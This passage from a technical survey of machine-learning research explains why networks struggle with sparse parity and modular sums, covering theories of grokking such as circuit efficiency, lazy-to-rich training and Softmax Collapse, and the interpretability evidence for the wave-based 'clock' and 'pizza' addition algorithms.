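One step of gradient descent therefore raises each of the two relevant weights three times as much as it lowers each of the other three. A single ReLU unit cannot compute parity, but its gradient already shows which bits matter. In general, the slope for a relevant bit depends on a product of k − 1 bits, and the slope for an irrelevant bit depends on a product of k + 1. Barak and colleagues call the difference in strength between these slopes the Fourier gap, after Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into sums of such products.

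The gap shrinks quickly as the task grows. For the same unit with 51 bits, four of them relevant, the slopes are about 0.00115 in size for the relevant bits and 0.00007 for the others. The random error in a slope averaged over B examples is about 0.7/√B, so it takes about 380,000 examples to reduce the error to the size of the larger slope. In general, the number of examples needed to identify the relevant bits from one gradient grows roughly like nᵏ⁻¹.

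Training can also work with small batches because small pushes in the right direction add up over many steps. Suppose each step pushes a relevant weight in the right direction by a thousandth of the typical random error. After t steps, the pushes total t times the size of one push, but the random errors partly cancel and grow only like √t. The two totals are equal after a million steps, and after that the pushes are larger. Accuracy hardly changes until the relevant weights stand out from the rest, even though training has been making progress.

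Barak and colleagues looked for this hidden progress by recording the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change would grow like √t under random errors alone, but in proportion to t under steady movement in one direction. During the plateau, its curve clearly differed from that of random movement. In small networks with a sine unit, they also computed the Fourier gap exactly and found that it widened during training.

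The PolyNet helps explain why success then comes so suddenly. In a simplified version, the bits fall into k groups with one relevant bit in each, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, this gives dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t). The weight reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. Until the relevant weight in each group is large, the many irrelevant weights together have more effect on the output. Barak and colleagues proved that, as the groups get larger, the network spends nearly all its training time with an error rate of at least 49%. With large batches, though, wide networks with the activation function zᵏ improved steadily from the start, which shows that a plateau isn't inevitable.

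Barak and colleagues' proof for ordinary ReLU networks covers a narrower range of settings than their experiments. It requires starting weights of a special form, an even k and batches of about nᵏ examples. It also doesn't explain the results on longer strings. The number of training steps grew as a fixed power of n on small tasks, but the power increased as n grew, so one can't safely predict the training time for 100 bits from a curve fitted at 10 to 30. They suspect that the weights drift during training, so that later gradients no longer measure the same signal as the first one.

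### Data, width, time and luck

Barak and colleagues gave their networks fresh examples at every step. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, asked what a network can do with a limited training set, and found that other resources can partly replace data. They express the statistical-query limit as a trade-off. For a network with r weights, trained for T steps with gradients accurate to within τ, to succeed with probability δ, it must satisfy

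r × T / τ² > ½ × δ × (number of candidate sets)

An accuracy of τ requires roughly 1/τ² examples. For (50, 10)-parity, a network with 1,000 weights trained for 1,000 steps would need at least about 2,600 examples to succeed in half of its runs, or 260 to succeed in one run out of 20. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, but the condition shows that a researcher can compensate for a small data set with a larger network, longer training or more attempts.

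Width helps because some hidden units start with useful weights by chance. Edelman and colleagues studied networks in which each hidden unit starts with s randomly chosen weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0. In (50, 4)-parity with s = 10, about one unit in 1,100 starts with all four relevant bits among its ten. For such a unit, there are effectively 210 possible sets of four bits instead of 230,300, so it needs far fewer examples. A network with 10,000 hidden units would contain about nine of these "lottery tickets".

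They then trained about 200,000 networks, with 10 to 100,000 hidden units and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, learned from fewer examples and needed fewer steps. Starting with only a few nonzero weights per unit had the same three benefits, and in smaller experiments two per unit worked best. These results can be reconciled, at least in part, with the earlier width experiments. Barak and colleagues supplied unlimited examples, so having a unit that needs fewer of them was less of an advantage, and they found only that the speed-up wasn't proportional to the width. On very small samples, some networks generalised only long after fitting their training examples. Narrower networks sometimes did worse with more data, which again fits the results of Liu and colleagues.

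Edelman and colleagues also tried wider networks and sparse starting weights on 16 classification tasks that use real tables of data. Such tables often resemble sparse parity in that only a few columns matter and small changes in them can change the answer. Wider networks nearly always did better, and sparse starting weights sometimes helped, especially when there was little training data. Some of the networks outperformed tuned random forests, a standard method for tables based on decision trees. Edelman and colleagues describe these comparisons as preliminary, and most of the theory has no direct counterpart in real data, where individual columns usually help predict the answer on their own.

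### Reaching the limit

The first proofs for general k left a gap between what gradient training provably achieves and the statistical-query limit. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap, apart from factors that grow logarithmically with n.

| Proof | Hidden units | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | depends only on k | nᵏ⁺¹ |
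| Edelman and colleagues, s starting weights | (n/s)ᵏ | n²(s/k)ᵏ⁻¹ |
| Kou and colleagues | depends only on k | nᵏ⁻¹ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For 50 bits and k = 4, nᵏ⁻¹ is 2,500 times fewer examples than nᵏ⁺¹. Each example gives each hidden unit one slope per input bit, so nᵏ⁻¹ examples amount to about nᵏ queries, which is the limit.

Their network uses the activation function zᵏ and has a solution that one can check by hand. For k = 2, it needs four hidden units, one for each combination of signs:

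(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

The output always has the same sign as the label. For larger k, the same construction uses 2ᵏ units.

To find such weights, Kou and colleagues used sign gradient descent. Each gradient step moves a weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged if its average slope is below a threshold. Weight decay then gradually removes the weights on irrelevant bits. With the activation zᵏ, some units would otherwise learn much faster than others, but the fixed step size makes them learn at similar rates. The number of steps grows only like k log n, but each step needs a batch of about nᵏ⁻¹ fresh examples. The researcher must also know k in advance to choose the activation function. The result proves that a gradient method can reach the limit, but not that standard training does. For k = 2, Glasgow had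 already proved in 2023 that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network needs only about n examples.

No gradient method of this kind can do much better on the original task, even with the best tuning. A large improvement requires different information or a different search method.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

The parity of many bits can be computed by repeatedly taking the XOR of two bits. With eight relevant bits, one can compute the parities of four pairs, combine these into two parities of four bits, and combine those into the answer. Barak and colleagues found that networks can sometimes learn such a decomposition on their own. They used layers that can compute the parity of only two bits, so four bits required two layers. The first layer would receive no useful gradient if trained alone, but when all layers were trained together, all ten runs succeeded in each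 setting, on up to 30 bits.

For larger parities, the trainer can provide the intermediate answers. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trained a network on parities in which half of the n bits are relevant. The network output each intermediate parity in turn before the final answer. During training, it received the correct results of the earlier steps (teacher forcing), and during testing it used its own. The final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, so 15 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each give at most 1.5%. They proved that with these intermediate labels, a simple recurrent network needs a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with n. Without the labels, plain gradient descent needs exponentially many.

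They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on 8 to 256 bits. On the 32-bit task, the network learned easily with intermediate labels but had learned nothing after more than two million steps without them. This is partly because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, but only 496 ways to choose the two bits behind a first-level label. The intermediate labels therefore supply much of the information that is hard to learn, and only someone who already knows the relevant bits can produce them.

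Kim and Suzuki extended the proof to a one-layer transformer that feeds its own outputs back in, a simple form of chain of thought. A fixed part of the network averages the values it selects, then maps an average of 0 to −1 and an average of 1 or −1 to +1. This computes the parity of two bits, because equal bits average to 1 or −1 and different bits average to 0. The network has to learn only which two values to select at each step. With teacher forcing and slightly more than n² examples, a single large gradient step is enough.

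Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoil all the later steps. An untrained step averages many random bits, gets a result near 0, and outputs −1 for almost every input. Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones produce varied outputs. The network then learns one level of the decomposition at a time and needs log₂ k updates for k relevant bits, or five when k is 32.

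They compared four training methods on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits, using 100,000 examples and small learning rates.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Final label only | no progress |
| Intermediate labels | some steps learned, final answer no better than chance |
| Intermediate labels and teacher forcing | solved |
| Intermediate labels and filter | solved |

### Sums of many terms

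Networks trained on modular sums of many numbers have a similar problem. Every number counts toward the sum, so the network doesn't have to find a hidden subset, but changing any one number changes the answer. The total of N random numbers below q averages about Nq/2, so it wraps around the modulus q about N/2 times, or 32 times for 64 numbers.

The auxiliary-modulus method of Kikuchi and colleagues makes some training labels easier by using a larger modulus. For example, 60 + 80 + 90 + 70 = 300, which wraps around three times modulo 97 and gives 9. Modulo 5 × 97 = 485, the sum doesn't wrap and the answer is 300. If 40% of the labels use the larger modulus, the average number of wraps falls by about a third, about as much as with the earlier method of adding zeros to the training inputs. Unlike intermediate parities, these labels can be computed from the ordinary sum, without knowing a hidden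 set.

Kikuchi and colleagues tested their method on sums of 64 terms with a modulus of 97, using a million examples and inputs given as angles. It reached 97.4% accuracy, against 58.7% for the older method with added zeros. They chose the multiple of the modulus and the share of changed labels by a search, which could favour their method. But in a separate test with 64 terms and a modulus of 433, even their worst setting reached 34.0%, compared with 11.4% for the older method. The older method was also fragile. In one test with eight terms, removing the network's bias terms cut the method's accuracy from 74.9% to 1.2%.

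For their largest sums, which had 128 terms and a modulus of 974,269, they counted an answer as correct if it was off by no more than 5% of the modulus.

| Method | 1 million examples | 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Added zeros | 9.5% | 93.9% |
| Auxiliary modulus | 97.0% | 100.0% |

Random guessing would score about 10% by this measure, because the accepted range extends 5% in each direction. With the added-zeros method, the network had therefore learned nothing measurable from a million examples. The tolerance allows errors of up to about 48,700, so these scores show only that the network can approximate the answer. The older method and the looser measure both come from research on attacking encryption schemes based on noisy modular sums.

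### Searching over programs

Another option is to search without gradient descent. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave a large language model 100 labelled examples and asked it to write a program that computes the labels. They collected up to five programs without changing the model's weights, ran them on another 100 examples and kept the one with the fewest errors.

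This method found the exact rule on 100-bit strings, for both three and ten relevant bits, when the model was GPT-5-Thinking or Gemini-3.1-Pro with access to tools such as code execution. The table compares it with other approaches to the same two tasks.

| Method | 3 relevant bits | 10 relevant bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, with tools | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, without tools | 50.1% | 50.4% |
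| GPT-5-Thinking predicts labels directly, with tools | 75% | 79% |
| Best small language model trained from scratch on the examples | 54.3% | 51.3% |

Gradient training still failed with more data. A small language model trained from scratch on 100,000 examples of the ten-bit task labelled all of them correctly but scored 50.7% on new ones.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits out of 100, so five guesses could not have found the right set by luck. The need for tools suggests that the language model ran code to analyse the examples before it answered. The labels had no noise, and 100 equations nearly determine 100 unknowns, so Gaussian elimination would have been enough. If that is how it succeeded, the advantage came from an algorithm that treats examples individually, and even a few wrong labels could remove much of it. The same method can also fail when the rule is short.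 It scored 50.1% when the label was the parity of the output of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that a program can call in one line.

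## Why can a network fit its training examples long before it learns the rule?

A network can fit its training examples by memorising them. It is harder to explain why some networks go on to learn the rule after training accuracy has reached 100%. Power and colleagues saw their longest reported delay when they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely moved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only after nearly a million steps. Between roughly steps 100 and 100,000, the loss on the unseen half rose because the network was assigning more probability to wrong answers.

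The delay shrinks or disappears on larger training sets and grows quickly on smaller ones. For the table of five-object rearrangements (the group S₅), each percentage point of the table removed from the training set increased the training needed to learn the rule by 40–50%. If this increase compounds, removing five points makes that training five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the training set shrank.

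Weight decay had the largest effect of the changes Power and colleagues tried on S₅, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less, so a preference for small weights seems to be only part of why weight decay works. Adding noise to the updates or the weights helped too. The learning rate had to lie within a range of about a factor of ten. The networks that never learned x³ + xy² + y had only memorised their training examples.

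### Memorising takes more weight as the data grows

Most of these networks train on the cross-entropy loss. Softmax turns the network's score for each class into a probability, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it after every answer is right. With 97 classes, if the correct score leads every other score by 5, the correct class has a probability of 61% and the loss is 0.50. Doubling all the scores changes no answer but cuts the loss to 0.004. Larger scores usually need larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights.

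*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) bases its explanation on this balance. It uses "circuit" for an internal mechanism that computes the scores, and calls a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. Memorising each additional example takes more weight, but a circuit that computes the rule needs no more weight for 5,000 examples than for 500. The generalising circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical number of examples. If it is also slower to learn, the network memorises first, and weight decay then gradually shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one. In a small simulation with two competing lookup tables, the delay disappeared when both were learned equally fast. When the generalising table was less efficient, the simulated network never generalised.

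They tested four predictions on transformers that learned addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same scores as the training set grew. Networks that had learned the rule did not.
- **Ungrokking.** A network that had learned the full table continued training on a small part of it. Below a critical size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from perfect to near zero, although every remaining example was consistent with the rule.
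- **No effect of decay strength.** Stronger or weaker weight decay left the critical size for ungrokking unchanged.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of both circuits. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling accuracy, such as 83%.

Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results, because nobody had reported it before and few people would have expected it. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, because its absence would not have contradicted the theory. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the runs with middling accuracy would have generalised fully with more training.

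The main gap in the explanation is that it relies on weight decay, but the million-step division run used Adam without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that gradient descent itself may slowly favour efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect.

### From nearly fixed features to learned ones

A network can also generalise late while its weights grow. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23. They used plain gradient descent and squared error, with no weight decay. The loss on unseen pairs still fell much later than the training loss, and the overall size of the weights increased throughout.

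Their explanation concerns features, the quantities that a network computes from its input and combines into an answer. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, the weights stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the slopes ∇f(w₀, x) act as fixed features, and training only adjusts how the network combines them. In rich training, the weights move far enough for the features themselves to change. Kumar and colleagues propose that grokking occurs when a network first fits its examples lazily, with features that don't suit the task, and learns better features only later.

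Multiplying a network's output by a larger constant α makes its training lazier. Suppose a toy network has one weight w, which starts at 1, and its output α(w² − 1) should equal 1. With α = 100, w only has to move to about 1.005, so the slope of the output with respect to w hardly changes. With α = 0.1, w has to reach about 3.3, and the slope more than triples.

In a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW on modular addition, lowering α shortened the delay until it had nearly vanished, and raising α lengthened it. Lowering α also removed a delay on MNIST that other researchers had produced by making the starting weights unusually large. The starting weights were just as large after α was lowered, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that large weights cause a delay by making training lazy. In their account, the amount of data also matters, because the network never generalises with too few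 examples, while with very many the training and test losses fall together.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why fixed features fail on modular addition with a proof about kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. A lazily trained network behaves approximately like a kernel method. One-hot encoding treats all symbols alike, so addition is exactly as hard for a network with random starting weights to learn as any version of the table with the symbols shuffled. No fixed set of features can suit all the shuffled versions at once. The paper proves that a kernel method with this symmetry must train on at least a constant fraction of the table, however large p is, or its expected squared error will be at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

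Networks that learn features need much less data than kernel methods. A network that fits its examples by a wide margin, relative to its largest weight, can generalise from about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The required share therefore halves each time p grows eightfold. The comparison isn't quite complete, because a model can have a large squared error and still rank the correct class first, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether kernel methods must also misclassify.

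The experiments agreed with the theory. The network's features hardly changed before it had fitted its training pairs, then changed drastically afterwards. With much smaller starting weights, training and test accuracy rose together, but more slowly. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) therefore attributes grokking to poor initialisation, and recommends changing the scale of the starting weights rather than waiting for the network to leave the lazy regime.

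Weight decay and feature learning can also be parts of the same process. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase in which the network reaches the lazy solution, then a slow phase in which it drifts among solutions that all fit the training data. Weight decay can start or speed up the drift. The explanations still differ on whether the weights have to shrink. The network trained modulo 23 is a clear counterexample, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal link between weight size and the delay remains unclear.

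### When the loss rounds to zero

Without weight decay, many networks trained with cross-entropy on a small part of the table never generalise. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced this to rounding. Softmax divides the exponential of each class's score by the total of all the exponentials. If everything is divided by the correct class's exponential, the total becomes 1 + r, where r is the sum of the wrong classes' exponentials relative to the correct one, and the loss is log(1 + r). As the scores grow, r shrinks. Once r falls below about 0.00000006, 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + r to exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient for the correct class both become 0. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

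On addition modulo 113 with a moderately large training set and no weight decay, test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when the collapse began. In 64-bit arithmetic, the collapse came later and accuracy rose further. When the training set contained only 40% of the addition table, the collapse came before accuracy on unseen pairs had improved at all. Setting the correct class's gradient to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is good evidence that the missing gradient is what stops it.

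StableMax, a variant of softmax, replaces the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. With it, networks that had been stuck at chance generalised without weight decay, again while their weights grew.

This also worked on sparse parity with a fixed sample of 2,000 strings, half of them used for training. A thousand noiseless examples are more than enough to determine the relevant bits, but a network with many more weights than examples can memorise the strings instead, including their irrelevant bits. Varma and colleagues cite work on sparse parity by William Merrill and colleagues, who found that a small subnetwork produces the generalising answers and grows as the network groks.

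StableMax prevents the collapse, but the networks still generalise late. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to what they call naïve loss minimisation. After a network has fitted its examples, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up all the scores, and the gradient increasingly points in that direction. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean an exact match. The part of the gradient that lies along the current weights only rescales them. With that part removed, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without weight decay or an initial period of overfitting.

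Squared error penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so training doesn't keep increasing them. This may be why Kumar and colleagues' network generalised without weight decay. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, so the loss function isn't the whole explanation.

How the numbers are encoded also affects how easily a network memorises. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot inputs with random 14-bit codes, one for each number, training and test accuracy rose together.

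StableMax changes both the loss function and the rounding, so results obtained with it can't separate their effects. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) removes only the rounding error. Its method never adds r to 1 before computing the gradient, so the gradient stays accurate until r falls to around 10⁻³⁸. The table shows test accuracy on addition modulo 31 in 32-bit arithmetic, with weight decay and half of the addition table used for training. The constant ε is the small number in Adam's denominator.

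| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate cross-entropy | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Standard cross-entropy | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| Standard, gradients shifted to sum to zero | 97.9% | 48.9% |

The exact gaps are uncertain because each setting had only three to five seeds and results for the standard version had a spread of about five percentage points. The difference is clearer in the training curves, where the loss under the standard calculation repeatedly fell to zero and then jumped. While the correct class's gradient is zero, Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. When weight decay brings some examples back into the range where the gradient is nonzero, Adam divides by this tiny average and takes a huge step. Accurate gradients removed the jumps, and networks generalised sooner on all five seeds.

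Other researchers had noticed that test accuracy often jumps at such spikes, known as slingshots, and suspected that the spikes cause grokking. Barron and colleagues find that the effect of a spike depends on the network. If the network normalises its features before the output layer and is trained without weight decay, each spike enlarges the weights, which acts like lowering the learning rate and can help. In a network with neither normalisation nor weight decay, one spike reduced test accuracy on a² + b² modulo 97 from 61% to 23%, while the accurate version went on to reach 85%. Spikes can't be necessary for grokking, since it also occurs with plain gradient descent.

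### Learning behind a flat loss

Rounding can't explain every delay. The networks that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained on addition modulo 31 generalised while their training loss stayed near 1.5. At that loss, the typical probability of the correct class is about 22%, far too low for 32-bit arithmetic to round it to 1.

The hidden features were changing throughout this period. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that the share of the hidden units' variation that depends only on the sum a + b modulo 31 grew from about 2% to 12%. They also fitted a separate output layer to the features at regular intervals, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on the unseen pairs by step 6,500 in every run, whereas the networks themselves took between 9,631 and 11,665 steps. A layer fitted to the features could therefore give mostly correct answers thousands of steps before the network's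 own output layer did. In transformers, however, the refitted layer lagged behind the network in all 30 runs.

They also proved that better features, rising accuracy and a nearly flat loss can occur together in a network with one hidden layer. In one of the two proofs, the loss can be arbitrarily close to zero. Both proofs start from specially constructed weights, so they don't guarantee that a network starting from ordinary random weights would ever reach this state. The experiments did start from random weights, so they are better evidence that this happens in practice, though only with the particular updates used.

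The flat period may consist of two stages. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) briefly raised or lowered weight decay and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. They repeated this from many points in 70 training runs, creating 239,260 branches. The tasks were sparse parity, modular addition and a simpler task in which the network decides whether two numbers are both odd or both even.

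Early in the plateau, changing the weight decay had no consistent effect, whatever the size or direction of the change. Later, larger increases reliably brought generalisation forward, and larger decreases delayed it. In one run on the simpler task, the network fitted its training set at epoch 375. The consistent pattern appeared at around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance, and test accuracy reached 95% at around epoch 9,600.

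This supports the idea that weight decay drives a slow drift, but only from partway through the plateau. It also weakens the simplest version of the weight-decay account, in which the network generalises once its weights have shrunk to the right size. On the simpler task, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau. Lin and Wang mainly analysed runs with a clear plateau and a sharp rise, so the pattern may not hold for networks that generalise gradually.

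### The same number of examples, split differently

Which examples the training set contains can matter as much as how many there are, though all these accounts focus mainly on the number. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. The network grokked when the half was chosen at random. When they always put (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split, accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low in all ten runs, although the network, optimiser and number of examples were the same.

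Tian and colleagues explain the delay by comparing two regions of low loss. One contains every setting of the weights that gives a low loss on the training pairs, and the other contains every setting that does so on the unseen pairs. A network that groks enters the first region and later reaches its overlap with the second. If the regions nearly coincide, a network that fits the training pairs almost always fits the unseen pairs too, so there is no delay. On this view, the mismatch between the regions is the primary cause, and learning rate, weight decay and starting weights are secondary because they affect only the network's route to the overlap.

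This partly restates the observation, because a network that fits the training pairs and fails on the others is by definition inside one region and outside the other. Nobody can measure the regions directly in a network of this size, so Tian and colleagues inferred their overlap from how often training succeeded across many learning rates and weight decays. On xʸ modulo 1997, as they added more of the table to the training set, runs that only memorised became rarer and runs that generalised without delay became more common. That fits their theory, but most theories of grokking also predict that more data helps.

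The altered split gives the more valuable result. With a random half of the table, each unseen pair has about an even chance of having its mirror image in the training set, but with the altered split, none do. The random half also covers about 75% of the unordered pairs, compared with 50% for the altered split. Tian and colleagues conclude that the critical size should be measured by effective information rather than by the number of examples. This amends the theory of Varma and colleagues but doesn't refute it.

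Even so, coverage can't be the only factor. A random 30% of a table covers about 51% of its unordered pairs, and the transformers that Janati and colleagues trained on 30% of the table modulo 113 usually generalised. That experiment used a different prime and network, but a network that fails at 50% coverage may need something other than information, such as training time. The delay before generalisation grows steeply as the training set shrinks, so some of the ten runs might have generalised if trained for longer.

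The altered split also produced slingshot spikes and a weak version of the wave-like structure that networks use to add modulo a prime. So neither sign is enough to predict that a network will generalise.

### When is it worth training longer?

A common rule is to stop training when the loss on unseen examples starts to rise. On division modulo 97, this rule would have ended the run at around step 100. Even at 100,000 steps, the limit Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the network would have been counted as failing a task it later solved almost perfectly. A finding that a method failed to generalise therefore holds only for the length of training tested.

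Training longer does not always help. If the loss has rounded to zero on most training examples and there is no weight decay, further steps are unlikely to help, but a more accurate loss calculation might. If the training set is below the critical size, longer training can make the network lose a rule it has already learned.

Removing the delay often takes less training than waiting for it to end. When the training set is close to the minimum size, adding a few more percentage points of the table can save most of the training time. Weight decay, smaller starting weights and a lower output scale have all shortened the delay in at least some networks. Researchers who want to know whether a method can learn a rule can try these changes first, and keep long runs for settings where the training loss is still above zero and the data is known to be sufficient. Prieto and colleagues cite reports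 of similar delays on vision and language tasks, but those tasks have no complete table from which researchers could generate more examples to find out how much data is enough.

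## Does a perfect score show that the network learned the intended rule?

A perfect score on every possible input proves that a network computes the intended function, because a function is determined by its answers. The score doesn't show what procedure the network uses to produce those answers. A stored table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would pass the same test as a network that adds. A perfect score on a sample of inputs doesn't prove even that the network computes the intended function, since it may have learned another rule that gives the same answers on that sample.

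Researchers examine a network's weights and the outputs of its hidden units to identify the algorithm it learned. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, where trained networks often represent numbers as angles.

### Adding numbers with waves

Suppose the numbers from 0 to p − 1 lie evenly spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding b to a then means turning from a by the angle that belongs to b. A network can use this to give each candidate answer c a score:

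score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The frequency k is a whole number from 1 to p − 1 and sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The score is 1 if c is the correct answer and lower for every other c. If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the correct class is 8 − 7 = 1.

| Class c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
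| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Average | −0.17 | 1.00 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right class, but the runners-up still score 0.62. All three waves peak at class 1, while their other high points fall on different classes and cancel when averaged. Averaging matters more for larger primes. For p = 113, the runner-up scores 0.998 with a single frequency, so a tiny error could change the answer. Averaging five well-spread frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) lowers that score to 0.52.

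The formula contains a + b, which the network doesn't have at the start. It has to combine a wave that depends on a with a wave that depends on b, and this requires something like multiplication. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that do this in a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Let A = 2πka/p + φ₁ and B = 2πkb/p + φ₂, where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. A hidden unit receives cos A + cos B and outputs

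(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The useful term is cos(A + B). The unit's output weight for class c is cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), and multiplying the two gives, among other terms,

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases cancel and leave the score from the table, so every hidden unit adds a wave that peaks at the correct class. The phases are otherwise random, so the unwanted terms nearly cancel when the network has many hidden units. The solution is approximate and becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

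Training produces weights of almost the same form. Gromov found periodic weights in networks trained with plain gradient descent or AdamW. In these networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was strongly concentrated around 0, more so with AdamW, and the trained phases cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases did. The same construction works for rules such as a² + b² once each input is replaced by its square.

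### Finding the waves in a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a version of this algorithm in a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. They began with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the network's embeddings. The later layers used five of those six, the same five as in the example above.

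Waves in the embeddings alone would be weak evidence, because the network might not use them. So Nanda and colleagues checked whether the waves could account for the network's output scores. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in these scores across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's output.

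They also changed the network and measured the effect on its loss.

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 units' outputs with their formulas | rises by 3% |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | rises significantly |
| Remove any other single frequency | no harm |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies | falls by 70% |
| Remove the ten directions that carry the five frequencies from the hidden layer to the scores | rises to 5.27 |

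A network that gave all 113 classes the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so the last change left the network worse than uninformed guessing. These interventions are the strongest evidence that the network uses the algorithm. If the waves were only a by-product, removing them would do little harm, and removing everything else would ruin the network.

The waves account for nearly all of the network's behaviour, but 79 hidden units did not fit the formula well, so Nanda and colleagues' description of the network as fully reverse-engineered is slightly too strong. Using the same measurements, they could also see the circuit forming before test accuracy rose. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and it applies to one small network and one task.

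### Clock or pizza?

Another network with a perfect score may compute its answers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied the attention mechanism, which controls how a transformer combines information from different positions. The method they call the clock algorithm adds two angles, which requires multiplying one quantity that depends on the input by another. Standard attention can do this multiplication. When they fixed the attention at a constant value, the network could no longer multiply this way, but it still learned the task.

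They concluded that it used a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm. The network averages the positions of a and b on the circle to get their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 3 and of 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices of the circle, and the network only has to work out which pair contains the midpoint. Absolute values are enough for that, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

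The pizza algorithm's scores have an additional factor:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. The table shows the correct class's score for three pairs whose answer is 1 modulo 7, with k = 1.

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
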